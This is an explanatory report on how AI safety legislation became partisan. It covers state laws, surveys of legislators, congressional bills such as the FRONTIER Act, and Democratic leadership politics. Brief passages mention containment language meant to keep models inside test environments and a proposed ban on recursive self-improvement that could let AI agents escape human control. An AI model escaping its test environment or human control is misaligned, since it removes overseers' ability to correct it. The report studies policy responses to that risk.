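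The fullest study of these early votes is *How New Issues Become Polarized*, published in 2026 by Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 (about 2 percent), from 44 states, responded. They also examined the votes and testimony on five laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022.

### What legislators agreed on

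Sixty-five percent of the legislators said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed on how to regulate it. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Among Republicans, 53 percent wanted less formal oversight and 8 percent wanted industry to regulate itself.

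| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% | 9 |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% | 29 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalized recommendations, as on social media | 53% | 48% | 5 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% | −3 |
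| Risks outweigh benefits in police use of AI | 51% | 18% | 33 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 |

The widest gaps concern policing and the military, which divided the parties long before AI. Self-driving vehicles and recommendation feeds had no such history.

Only about 43 of the survey's respondents were Democrats and 84 were Republicans, so by a rough calculation, a gap of less than about 17 points between the parties could be due to chance. The 29-point gap on formal regulation exceeds that, but the parties could still differ by ten points on starting now, despite their apparent agreement. Legislators who answer an emailed survey about AI are also probably more interested in it than their colleagues. No respondents came from California, which later passed the first law on frontier developers.

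### Four triggers for a party split

Jacobson and her coauthors identify four things that can trigger a partisan vote on a new subject. The first is the problem definition, which is the harm sponsors say they want to fix. The second is the policy tool, such as a notice to consumers, a report to a regulator or a ban. The third is the stakeholders, the groups that testify and lobby, because legislators often take their presence as a hint about which side to join. The fourth is the policy area, the established field the bill seems to belong to, such as policing or insurance, where each party may already have a position and allies.

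AI can fit into many policy fields, so sponsors have some choice of where to place a bill. A bill on hiring software could be a labor, civil rights or privacy bill. The study uses "subsystem shopping" to mean looking for the field where a proposal will meet the least resistance. A policy subsystem is the set of officials, interest groups and experts who regularly deal with one subject.

Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk assessment is the clearest success. Courts use these tools to help decide which defendants to release before trial. The original bill, by Republican Representative Chaney, required proof that the tools were free of bias. Its supporters warned that algorithms could bring racial bias into the courts, but another representative denied this. A spokesman for the state's criminal defense lawyers called the danger theoretical and said the bail system was already unfair to people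 without money. The bill barely got out of committee.

Supporters of the Idaho bill then changed their argument. Chaney said his main concern was that nobody could see how much weight a tool gave to each factor. He and his allies dropped the requirement to prove that a tool was unbiased, but kept a rule that opened its documents to the public, with no exception for trade secrets. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union had also described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of an algorithm in Medicaid decisions, which made the bill look like a rule about government software in general. Idaho's heavily Republican legislature passed the bill unanimously.

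We can't tell from this case whether a better argument would have been enough, because the law was weakened at the same time. Some opponents had doubted that anyone could certify a tool as unbiased, and the amendment removed that objection. The bill also had help from the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail bonds and would lose business if courts released more defendants without bail. Support from a familiar industry made it easier for Republicans to vote for regulation.

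Colorado's 2021 law on insurance pricing had none of these advantages. It required insurers to test their algorithms for discrimination against protected groups and report the results. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for major changes, and no academics testified. The debate was about race and a new duty on business, in a field where the parties had long disagreed about regulation, and the bill passed on a party-line vote.

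A year later Colorado considered a bill to stop police and public schools from acquiring more facial recognition tools while a working group wrote rules for them. This was stricter than self-testing, but some Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for it. Six academics supported the bill. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry association and one from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Even the police chiefs' association wanted to pause new purchases. Because the bill also covered schools, the debate didn't become just an argument about policing.

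The facial recognition bill also limited the government, while the insurance bill limited private companies. Republicans usually find limits on government easier to support, which alone might explain the votes. This difference still seemed to matter in 2026. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* reports that Republicans in states such as Pennsylvania and West Virginia were working with Democrats on safeguards against AI surveillance.

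### Agreement that may not last

In 2019, Illinois required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Both parties supported it. Two years later, an amendment required companies to report the race and ethnicity of their applicants if they relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, and a Republican representative argued that the burden was minimal, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

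The study warns that early agreement of this kind may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which the parties support the same modest rule for opposite reasons. Republicans may accept a notice requirement because it costs companies little, implies that using AI in hiring is acceptable and may head off stricter rules. Democrats may accept it because nothing stronger can pass yet, and plan to seek more later. Representative Flowers, an Illinois Democrat, argued that notice alone might give employers cover for using AI that discriminates.

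Pseudo-consensus would be a serious problem for AI risk legislation. Both parties might vote to make companies publish their safety plans, then split over a proposal to let the government judge whether those plans are good enough.

The framework has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It rests on a few cases that differ in several ways at once, so it cannot show which trigger matters most. The researchers chose only bills that became law, which excludes any bill that partisan opposition killed. Their evidence also predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Since then, they write, AI developers have coordinated their lobbying better, and the parties have begun to argue over stronger rules.

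Another survey suggests that the parties moved closer together at first. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, which halved the partisan gap from 32 points to 16.

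The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect through 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2023. Public attention to climate change had pushed the parties apart, but attention to AI seems to have moved Republican officials toward the Democratic position when few national leaders had taken sides. Still, the question was only whether government should regulate AI, and state legislators had agreed about that too. Democrats in the local survey supported most specific policies more than Republicans did.

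### Frontier laws in Democratic states

None of the early laws dealt with frontier models, so later bills are a new test of the four triggers. The table lists four of these bills.

| Bill | Sponsors | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Democrat | Assembly 48–15, Senate 30–9 | Veto by a Democratic governor |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Democrats | Assembly 59–7, Senate 29–8 | Law |
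| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Democrats | House unanimous, five Republican senators opposed | Law |
| Utah HB 286, 2026 | Republican | Unanimous in a House committee | No final vote |

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, would have covered companies that spent at least $100 million to train a model. They would have had to test whether the model could help someone cause critical harm, such as an attack on infrastructure, and give their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. According to CalMatters (2024), the Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 in May.

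Opposition grew over the summer, but the most visible split was among Democrats. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* reports Nancy Pelosi's criticism of the bill. Devon Mathis, a Republican Assembly member, supported it, saying that "Big Tech" should play by some kind of rule. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

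Newsom then asked a group of experts to propose a framework, and Wiener based SB 53 on the group's June 2025 report. A California Legislature analysis describes it as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" centered on transparency. Choosing a softer tool and taking advice from academics was close to what the study of early laws would recommend.

Republican support for SB 53 fell as its requirements grew. In May 2025 the bill only protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0, with all ten Republicans voting for it, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Over the summer, Wiener added duties to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with fines for violations. He also proposed independent audits starting in 2030 but later dropped them.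 LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists a final Senate vote of 29 to 8. Only three senators had not voted in May, so at least five of the eight opponents had supported the earlier version.

In the Assembly, four of the 59 votes for SB 53 came from Republicans. Republicans held 20 of the 80 seats and only seven members voted no, so at least nine Republicans did not vote. A legislator who skips the vote avoids both endorsing new regulation and opposing a safety law, which fits Weaver's account of blame avoidance.

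Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. According to PYMNTS, it requires developers to disclose their assessments of AI risks and their plans for reducing them. Alex Bores, also a Democrat, sponsored the act. An AI industry super PAC later spent millions to keep him out of Congress.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report dangerous incidents within 72 hours (24 if lives are in imminent danger), and hire outside auditors every year. No other state requires annual audits. Some duties begin in January 2027, and the safety plans and audits become mandatory a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine 2026, *Illinois Enacts Frontier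 AI Safety Law*).

Audits are a stricter requirement than publishing a plan, so the framework predicts more Republican opposition. But the 2026 law passed with no votes against it in the House and only five in the Senate. In 2021, a reporting rule with no penalties lost some Republican votes in the same legislature. The difference may be that the 2021 rule concerned race and would have applied to ordinary employers, including small businesses, while the 2026 law concerned mass casualties and cyberattacks and covered a few very large companies.

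The companies' position probably mattered too. In the 2021 survey, Republican legislators gave far more weight to private companies' views than Democrats did. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic, which faced regulation under the bill, both supported it, though TechNet, a technology trade group, objected to the audits. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI favors "reverse federalism", in which states pass nearly identical laws that add up to a national standard. Its support may therefore depend on no state going much further than the others.

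The audits are also limited. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that auditors will check only whether a company follows its own plan. A company could pass and still release a dangerous model. Wisor wants outsiders to judge whether a model is ready for release, and a bill requiring that would better test whether Illinois has a real consensus.

Republican votes in these states are weak evidence for another reason. Democrats controlled all three legislatures and could have passed the bills alone, so a Republican gained little by voting no. Some may have voted yes because the law was going to pass anyway.

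Politicians also used the law to criticize the other party even though it had passed with votes from both. Almost every Republican in the Illinois legislature voted for SB 315 or let it pass. When Governor J.B. Pritzker, a Democrat, signed it, he said that Congress and the president had been unwilling to act because many of them were "captive to special interests".

### Republican bills that Republicans stopped

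Utah is a harder test because Republicans control its legislature. In 2026 Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed HB 286, which would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans and protected employees who reported dangers. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) defended the bill on conservative grounds. The bill would have created no new agency and no private right to sue, which had divided Republicans over privacy in 2024. A House committee approved it unanimously.

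Utah's HB 286 died even though none of the four triggers was present. On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the state's Republican Senate leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), that called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The House majority leader then moved to set the bill aside, and it never got a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns and that legislators would keep studying the bill.

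Fiefia told NPR that the White House had not explained its objection (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026). The objection was most likely about policy, since Trump wants one national approach to AI and has criticized the "patchwork" of state laws. Utah News Dispatch reported that a separate Utah bill on companion chatbots kept advancing, which suggests that the White House objected mainly to duties on developers. Party rivalry cannot explain the outcome, because a Republican wrote the bill and Republicans stopped it.

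Some Republicans resisted Trump's pressure on Utah over an AI bill. Governor Spencer Cox said that states should lead on AI policy, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). Republican lawmakers from several states objected in a joint letter to officials "seeking to pressure lawmakers in Utah and other states" (quoted in Mintz, 2026). Neither protest revived the bill.

Jacobson and her coauthors studied laws that passed before any president had taken a strong position on state AI rules, so their framework doesn't account for an order from a party's leader. Utah's case suggests that such an order can outweigh favorable conditions on all four triggers. It can also make the issue look more partisan than the legislators are. By the summer of 2026, all three states with frontier laws had Democratic governors, although a Republican had written a similar bill and Republicans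 on his committee had voted for it. A voter who knew only which states had acted could reasonably conclude that AI safety was a Democratic cause.

In Florida, Republican Governor Ron DeSantis wanted an "AI Bill of Rights," but the Republican House Speaker refused it. The bill was mainly about chatbots and children. It would have kept minors from using companion chatbots without a parent's consent (Caputo 2026, *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'*), so it was not AI risk legislation. The state Senate passed it with support from both parties, but the House did not take it up. The Senate passed it again in a special session in late April, and the House refused again.

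The Trump administration had contacted the Speaker, Daniel Perez, to discourage the bill, and Perez said that Washington should handle the subject. But he was also feuding with DeSantis, whose influence had declined since he lost the 2024 presidential primaries to Trump. Axios' *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills* (2026) reports that Perez turned down the governor's vaccine bill in the same session, which makes it less likely that AI policy was his only concern. Politicians can also deny credit to rivals in their own party, and DeSantis might have wanted to run for president again.

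Later events may show which reason mattered more. The Miami Herald reported that Perez expected the next Speaker, Sam Garrison, to address AI if Congress did not. DeSantis leaves office in January 2027. If Garrison's House then passes much the same bill while Congress still has no law and the White House still objects, the dispute with DeSantis was probably the main obstacle.

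## Is AI safety becoming one party's issue in Congress?

State legislators cast most of their early votes on AI before national leaders had set party positions. Congress also began its work on AI without clear party lines. In 2024 House leaders appointed 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to a task force on AI, which ended the year with a 253-page report and 85 recommendations. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, told NOTUS that all 24 members backed the recommendations and that the work was "a really fun experience."

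Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat who joined Congress in 2023, told the same reporter that "a lot of that bipartisanship ground to a halt." That is true of how members talk about AI but less true of the safety bills, most of which still have sponsors from both parties, though few sponsors overall.

### How members talk about AI

In June 2026 the reporter, Anusha Mathur, tried to sort every member of Congress by attitude toward AI. She used public statements and sponsored bills to label members generally positive, generally critical or mixed, and emailed all of them to ask whether she had it right. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. She found enough material to place 256 of the 535 members. The table leaves out the few independents, and its "mixed" column is derived from the other two.

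| Party | Generally positive | Mixed | Generally critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans (118) | nearly 70% | more than 15% | less than 15% |
| Democrats (134) | less than 15% | more than 25% | nearly 60% |

Mathur calls her method subjective, but the difference is too large for a few doubtful labels to explain. The bigger problem is that the labels combine views on different AI issues. She counted Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, as likely positive because he wanted faster permits for AI infrastructure, and she counted sponsors of a bill protecting state AI laws as likely critical. A senator can want data centers built quickly and also want the government to test frontier models. So the database shows that the parties disagree about AI in general, but not that they disagree about AI risk legislation.

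The database also omits more than half of Congress. Members who have said almost nothing about AI have probably thought least about it, and if they behave like the voters in Barber and Pope's experiments, they will be the quickest to follow a party leader. The database may therefore overstate how divided Congress was in June and understate how divided it could become.

Democrats were less comfortable with their label than Republicans were. Mathur first put a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, but moved them after their offices called, emailed and texted to object. The final group was nearly 60 percent of the 134 Democrats, or about 80 members, so the first version had about 92, or 69 percent, almost the same as the share of Republicans who were positive. The only Republican office to ask for a change wanted its boss moved from mixed to positive.

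### Who sponsors the bills

The table lists the main AI risk bills of 2025 and 2026 and one borderline case, a moratorium on data centers. It shows only lead sponsors, except for the FRONTIER Act, where it shows everyone who had signed on by early September 2026.

| Bill | Republicans | Democrats and independents | Main tool | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Josh Hawley | Richard Blumenthal | Federal evaluation of advanced systems | No Senate vote |
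| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Erin Houchin | Lori Trahan, Scott Peters, Suhas Subramanyam | Outside verifiers, incident reports, emergency orders | Sent to two House committees in July 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Celeste Maloy | Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer | Safety frameworks, incident reports, fines, emergency orders | Outline only, November 2026 |
| "Kill switch" bill | Nathaniel Moran | Ted Lieu | A shutdown control that a person operates | No House vote before the election |
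| AI safety board bill | none | Mark Warner | A federal safety board | Blocked in the Senate |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | none | Bernie Sanders | A halt to data center construction | No Senate vote |

The bill by Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the Department of Energy run an evaluation program. Developers could not release an advanced system without taking part, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

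According to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, the FRONTIER Act would have licensed private bodies, called "independent verification organizations," continually assess whether the largest developers' safety plans reduce catastrophic risk. That goes beyond the Illinois law, whose auditors check only whether a company follows its own plan. The secretary of commerce could also order a company to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

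Obernolte, the California Republican who leads the bill, is not a critic of the industry. A statement from his office promises to protect Americans from catastrophic risk without "undermining American innovation." According to Roll Call, he also wrote the House Science Committee's bill on the federal standards center. His willingness to let a federal official stop a model suggests that strong regulatory powers alone do not make a bill Democratic.

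The SAFE AI Act, from Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, uses nearly the same tools as the FRONTIER Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models." The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act would preempt state laws that impose new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers, while Jacobs describes her bill as "a floor – not a ceiling."

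Both parties are divided over whether states should set their own AI rules. Peters and Jacobs, Democrats from neighboring San Diego districts, have signed on to bills with opposite rules on state law. Among Republicans, Obernolte wants one national standard, while Maloy, who represents part of Utah, praised the SAFE AI Act for leaving room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own." She said this nine months after the White House helped kill Utah's frontier AI bill.

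### Trahan's trouble with preemption

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has given up the most to work across party lines. In June 2026 she and Obernolte published the Great American AI Act, the 269-page draft whose three-year preemption covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to her office's guide, the draft would preempt a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labeling AI content. The guide described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized."

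Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging her to oppose such a ban. The group's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked that the draft addressed catastrophic risk and had bipartisan sponsors, but he also opposed preemption.

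The bill that Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July would preempt state law more narrowly than the earlier version. According to BillTrack50, it would override state requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reports but let states keep their authority to protect consumers and children. State rules on training data and labels also appear to survive. But the bill is still clearly aimed at state frontier AI laws, so the revision did little to address the safety groups' main complaint.

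Trahan kept her name on the bill, so it would be too hasty for Republicans to conclude from this history that Democrats won't be able to deliver their half of a trade. But the pressure came from groups that Democrats will be listening to in 2027, when they run the committees.

### Does the support spread?

The six members who released a draft of the FRONTIER Act in June and introduced the bill in July were still its only sponsors in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By contrast, more than 60 senators had cosponsored the Kids Online Safety Act before the Senate passed it in 2024.

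The small number of cosponsors may be partly deliberate. Sponsors of bipartisan bills sometimes accept new cosponsors only in pairs, one from each party, so a shortage of willing Republicans can hold down the number of Democrats. Congress was also away for most of August. But signing a popular bill that has no vote coming is about the easiest way for a member to take a position, so a list that stays at six suggests either that few members had been asked or that signing was harder than it looked.

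Pairing also makes sponsor lists a poor guide to how much each party wants a law. The four joint bills in the table list six Republicans and seven Democrats, but their sponsors sought partners from the other party, so the lists would look balanced even if 200 Democrats and ten Republicans were ready to vote yes.

None of those 13 members appears on more than one of the four bills. When members write separate, similar bills and don't sign each other's, that is one sign of a fight over credit. But each of the rival teams here includes both parties. If they are competing for credit, they are competing as individuals, much as Blackburn and Blumenthal competed with the House members who wrote the children's safety package. They also cooperate outside the bills. In September, Trahan and Beyer, whose bills differ on preemption, led a joint appeal, announced in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan,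 Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

Subramanyam wanted to strengthen the FRONTIER Act further. After an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, he pressed for a September markup and for language on containment, meaning measures to keep a model inside its test environment (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But in mid-September, Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would take no action on AI before the election. The Senate's separate talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

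### The Democrats' bid after the midterms

On November 19, sixteen days after the election, Democrats took two different approaches to AI safety. In the House, Jacobs and Beyer released the SAFE AI outline with a Republican. In the Senate, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates to lead his caucus, about how AI could help the party.

Hickenlooper said Democrats had "a two-year audition" before the 2028 presidential election. He proposed a select committee on AI, a special panel outside the regular committees, and argued that it would keep "an even brighter, constant spotlight on AI, positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust." This was a clear bid for what political scientists call issue ownership.

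The letter from Hickenlooper's Senate office also asks for outside evaluation of models, protection against AI-aided cyberattacks and biological weapons, and clear rules for holding companies accountable. Nothing in it suggests that Hickenlooper would refuse Republican votes. He was also writing to Democrats about a Democratic leadership race, and they would expect an appeal to the party's interests. Still, the letter never mentions Republicans as possible partners, which is odd because its plan needs four of their votes to end a filibuster.

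Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, had already made AI central to his campaign. At a news conference that day, he called for mandatory safeguards, making companies liable for harm, and changing Senate procedures that let bills opposed by powerful companies languish. "We need a Senate that's equal to the AI age," he said (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). The remark was partly an attack on Schumer, who had led the caucus for a decade.

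A few days later Van Hollen answered Hickenlooper with a plan of his own, which Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, summarized. The plan would:

- bring existing bipartisan bills to the floor, including mandatory independent evaluation of leading developers
- prohibit recursive self-improvement that could let AI agents escape human control
- create a bipartisan joint committee of the House and Senate
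- revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until 1995.

Schumer's spokesperson replied that Schumer had worked for months with incoming Democratic committee chairs on an AI agenda that would draw on work from across the caucus, and that he would "hit the ground running" in January. In 2023 and 2024, by contrast, Schumer ran a series of forums on AI and then published a roadmap for legislation with one other Democrat and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. That effort produced no law on frontier AI, so he has some reason to try another approach. But if Democratic chairs draft a bill before showing it to Republicans, Republicans can claim less credit for it.

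Schumer won on December 1 by 38 votes to 12 in a secret ballot, according to two sources cited in ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). The result is poor evidence of what Democratic senators think about AI. The two men agree on most issues, and Van Hollen argued mainly that the party needed a new face, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Schumer's allies pointed to the party's election victories and his experience.

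The race probably mattered more for the promises the candidates made to win it. The two senators were seeking the same votes, so each had a reason to sound at least as serious about AI as the other, and neither gained anything by talking about what Republicans would accept. Schumer now has to produce the "comprehensive legislation" his office promised. If he can't find the votes, blaming Republicans will be easier than settling for less and explaining why to his caucus.

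Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, who backed Van Hollen, has begun to blame Republicans for inaction. In early December she called for an immediate pause on developing advanced models and building data centers. "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing," she told Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*. Sanders, who also backed Van Hollen, wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

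These demands could help the joint bills by making audits look moderate. They could also shape how Republican voters see AI safety, because those voters would hear about it from Sanders before they heard about it from Maloy. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, complained that people in Washington too often frame the debate as a choice between doing nothing and banning AI.

### The fight over a special committee

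At least five Democrats have proposed a new committee on AI, and the proposals differ in how much power they would take from existing chairs.

| Who proposed it | Form | Described as bipartisan |
|---|---|---|
| Ted Lieu | House select committee | Yes |
| Ben Ray Luján | Senate select committee | Yes |
| John Hickenlooper | Senate select committee | No |
| Chris Van Hollen | Joint committee | Yes |
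| Elissa Slotkin | Joint committee | Yes |

Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, made his proposal before the election, arguing that Congress needed a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Lieu had privately pitched his own proposal to Democratic leaders in case they won the House. By November 20, Senate Democrats were debating how best to move quickly, and *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026) treated the select committee as one option.

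The case for a special committee is that AI touches every standing committee's work, as Van Hollen argues, so no single one can write a whole law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, and either could delay its part. The case against is that a new panel takes time to set up and gives existing chairs a rival. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and in line to chair it, has a stake in the question even if she has not publicly opposed a special committee. In October she published her own framework, which centers on a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). In 2022 she declined to join a privacy deal that the three other committee leaders had made.

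Hickenlooper says his committee would "complement" the others, which suggests it would hold hearings and leave the drafting to them. Slotkin's model, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, is far stronger. Congress created it in 1946, and unlike almost every other joint committee, it could send bills to the floor. Cantwell would lose much more to Slotkin's committee than to Hickenlooper's.

A committee that serves a party's image may not outlast that party's majority, as happened in climate policy. In 2007 Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a House select committee on global warming, over the objections of John Dingell, the Democratic chair whose committee handled the subject. It could hold hearings but not write bills, and Republicans abolished it when they took the House in 2011. By contrast, the House's select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party had support from both parties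 from the start. The Republican majority created it in January 2023 with the votes of 146 Democrats, and it continued into the next Congress.

Hickenlooper's argument is awkward because Democrats would need Republican help to create the select committee. Creating one takes a resolution, which senators can filibuster like most other business. Hickenlooper has recommended the committee, in writing, as a way to make voters trust Democrats.

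### Republicans who want rules, and Democrats who hesitate

Some Republicans would resist leaving AI safety to Democrats. At a September 30 hearing, Hawley promoted legislation that would make technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes this stance as putting him at odds with much of his party and the White House. More Republicans may share his support for regulation than the database suggests. No Republican Mathur interviewed said there should be no regulation at all, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a House Republican proposal that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years.

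Not every Republican who criticizes AI companies will vote for a safety bill. Thomas Massie of Kentucky, who is leaving the House, told his followers that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote. His argument is as much a reason to distrust the FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI or Anthropic might like, as to want a tougher bill.

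New groups keep forming across party lines. Beyer, Whitesides and Moran are starting the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Newsweek describes as the first to focus on the safety and security risks of advanced AI. In September, Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Subramanyam founded another caucus, which focuses on small AI businesses and also hopes to work on a federal framework. A caucus cannot write or block a bill, but members who join one publicly declare an interest their party leaders may not share. Moran, a Texas Republican, has done so after the president, a fellow Republican, dismissed the danger.

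On September 14, in the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with their fears about AI, Trump wrote that AI taking over the world was "a HOAX" and compared it to the Russia investigation and his impeachments. This is about as strong a party cue as a president can give Republican voters who know little about AI, because it groups a technical warning with accusations that Republicans already blame on Democrats. Magaziner says the damage in Congress began earlier, when Trump took a "hands-off approach at the beginning of his term."

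The administration's actions have been less consistent than the post. In June Trump signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, and the White House has a Task Force for Super Intelligence under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Cantwell and Rounds jointly wrote to Clayton asking for a comprehensive approach, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Trump has dismissed the risk but also has a task force on it, so he can still change course, and Republicans in Congress have some political cover if they want to act first. He can also change his mind about people quickly. A week after writing that it would be "very hard" to work with Schumer, he said that Schumer "deserves it."

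Democrats have not embraced the role Hickenlooper offers them. Dave Min, a California Democrat, warned at a roundtable early in 2026 that AI could lead to "a revolution on our hands." When Mathur asked whether he was a critic, he sent a statement that began with AI's "tremendous innovation," and she moved him to the mixed group. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution suggested to her that the industry's campaign money was one reason for this caution. Some Democrats also fear falling behind China.

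Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society, however, listed reasons for Democrats to turn against the AI industry: AI threatens organized labor, data centers may worsen climate change, and technology executives have stood visibly beside Trump. All three would push Democrats toward hostility to AI companies in general, but Democrats could act on them without caring about catastrophic risk. The party could therefore become identified with opposition to AI without passing a law about frontier models.

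The midterms will have changed the Democrats' incentives, since a majority can be blamed for doing nothing, but voters had not assigned the issue to either party when AP-NORC asked in September. The best early evidence will come from the sponsor lists, because the current bills' sponsors must collect signatures again in January. A member of the majority usually leads a House bill, so Trahan would probably introduce the next FRONTIER Act and Obernolte would sign second. If returning Republicans will not cosponsor the same text once a Democrat leads it, the bill's terms cannot be the reason.

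## Did rivalry over credit stop the Senate's AI safety bill in 2026?

In early September 2026, the Senate's Republican majority leader, the Republican chair of its Commerce Committee and a senior Democrat were writing an AI safety bill together. On September 10, people close to the talks thought the bill could appear within a week. By September 29, five weeks before the election, the talks had stopped. If fights over credit stop AI bills, the evidence should be easiest to find this close to an election. But the talks also followed more than a year of argument over whether Washington should override state AI laws, which could also explain why they failed.

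### Three attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget reconciliation bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, wrote a Senate version that tied the ban to federal broadband money. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported in late June that most of the 47 Democrats opposed the ban, so only a handful of the 53 Republicans had to join them. Josh Hawley of Missouri vowed to strip it from the bill, and Rand Paul of Kentucky said he would support an amendment to do so.

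Cruz then made a deal with Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican. The ban would last five years, and states could keep laws that protected children online or people's names, images and likenesses, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn soon withdrew from the deal, telling Axios (2025) that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most." She joined Democrats in an amendment to remove the ban (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*), and on July 1 the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1.

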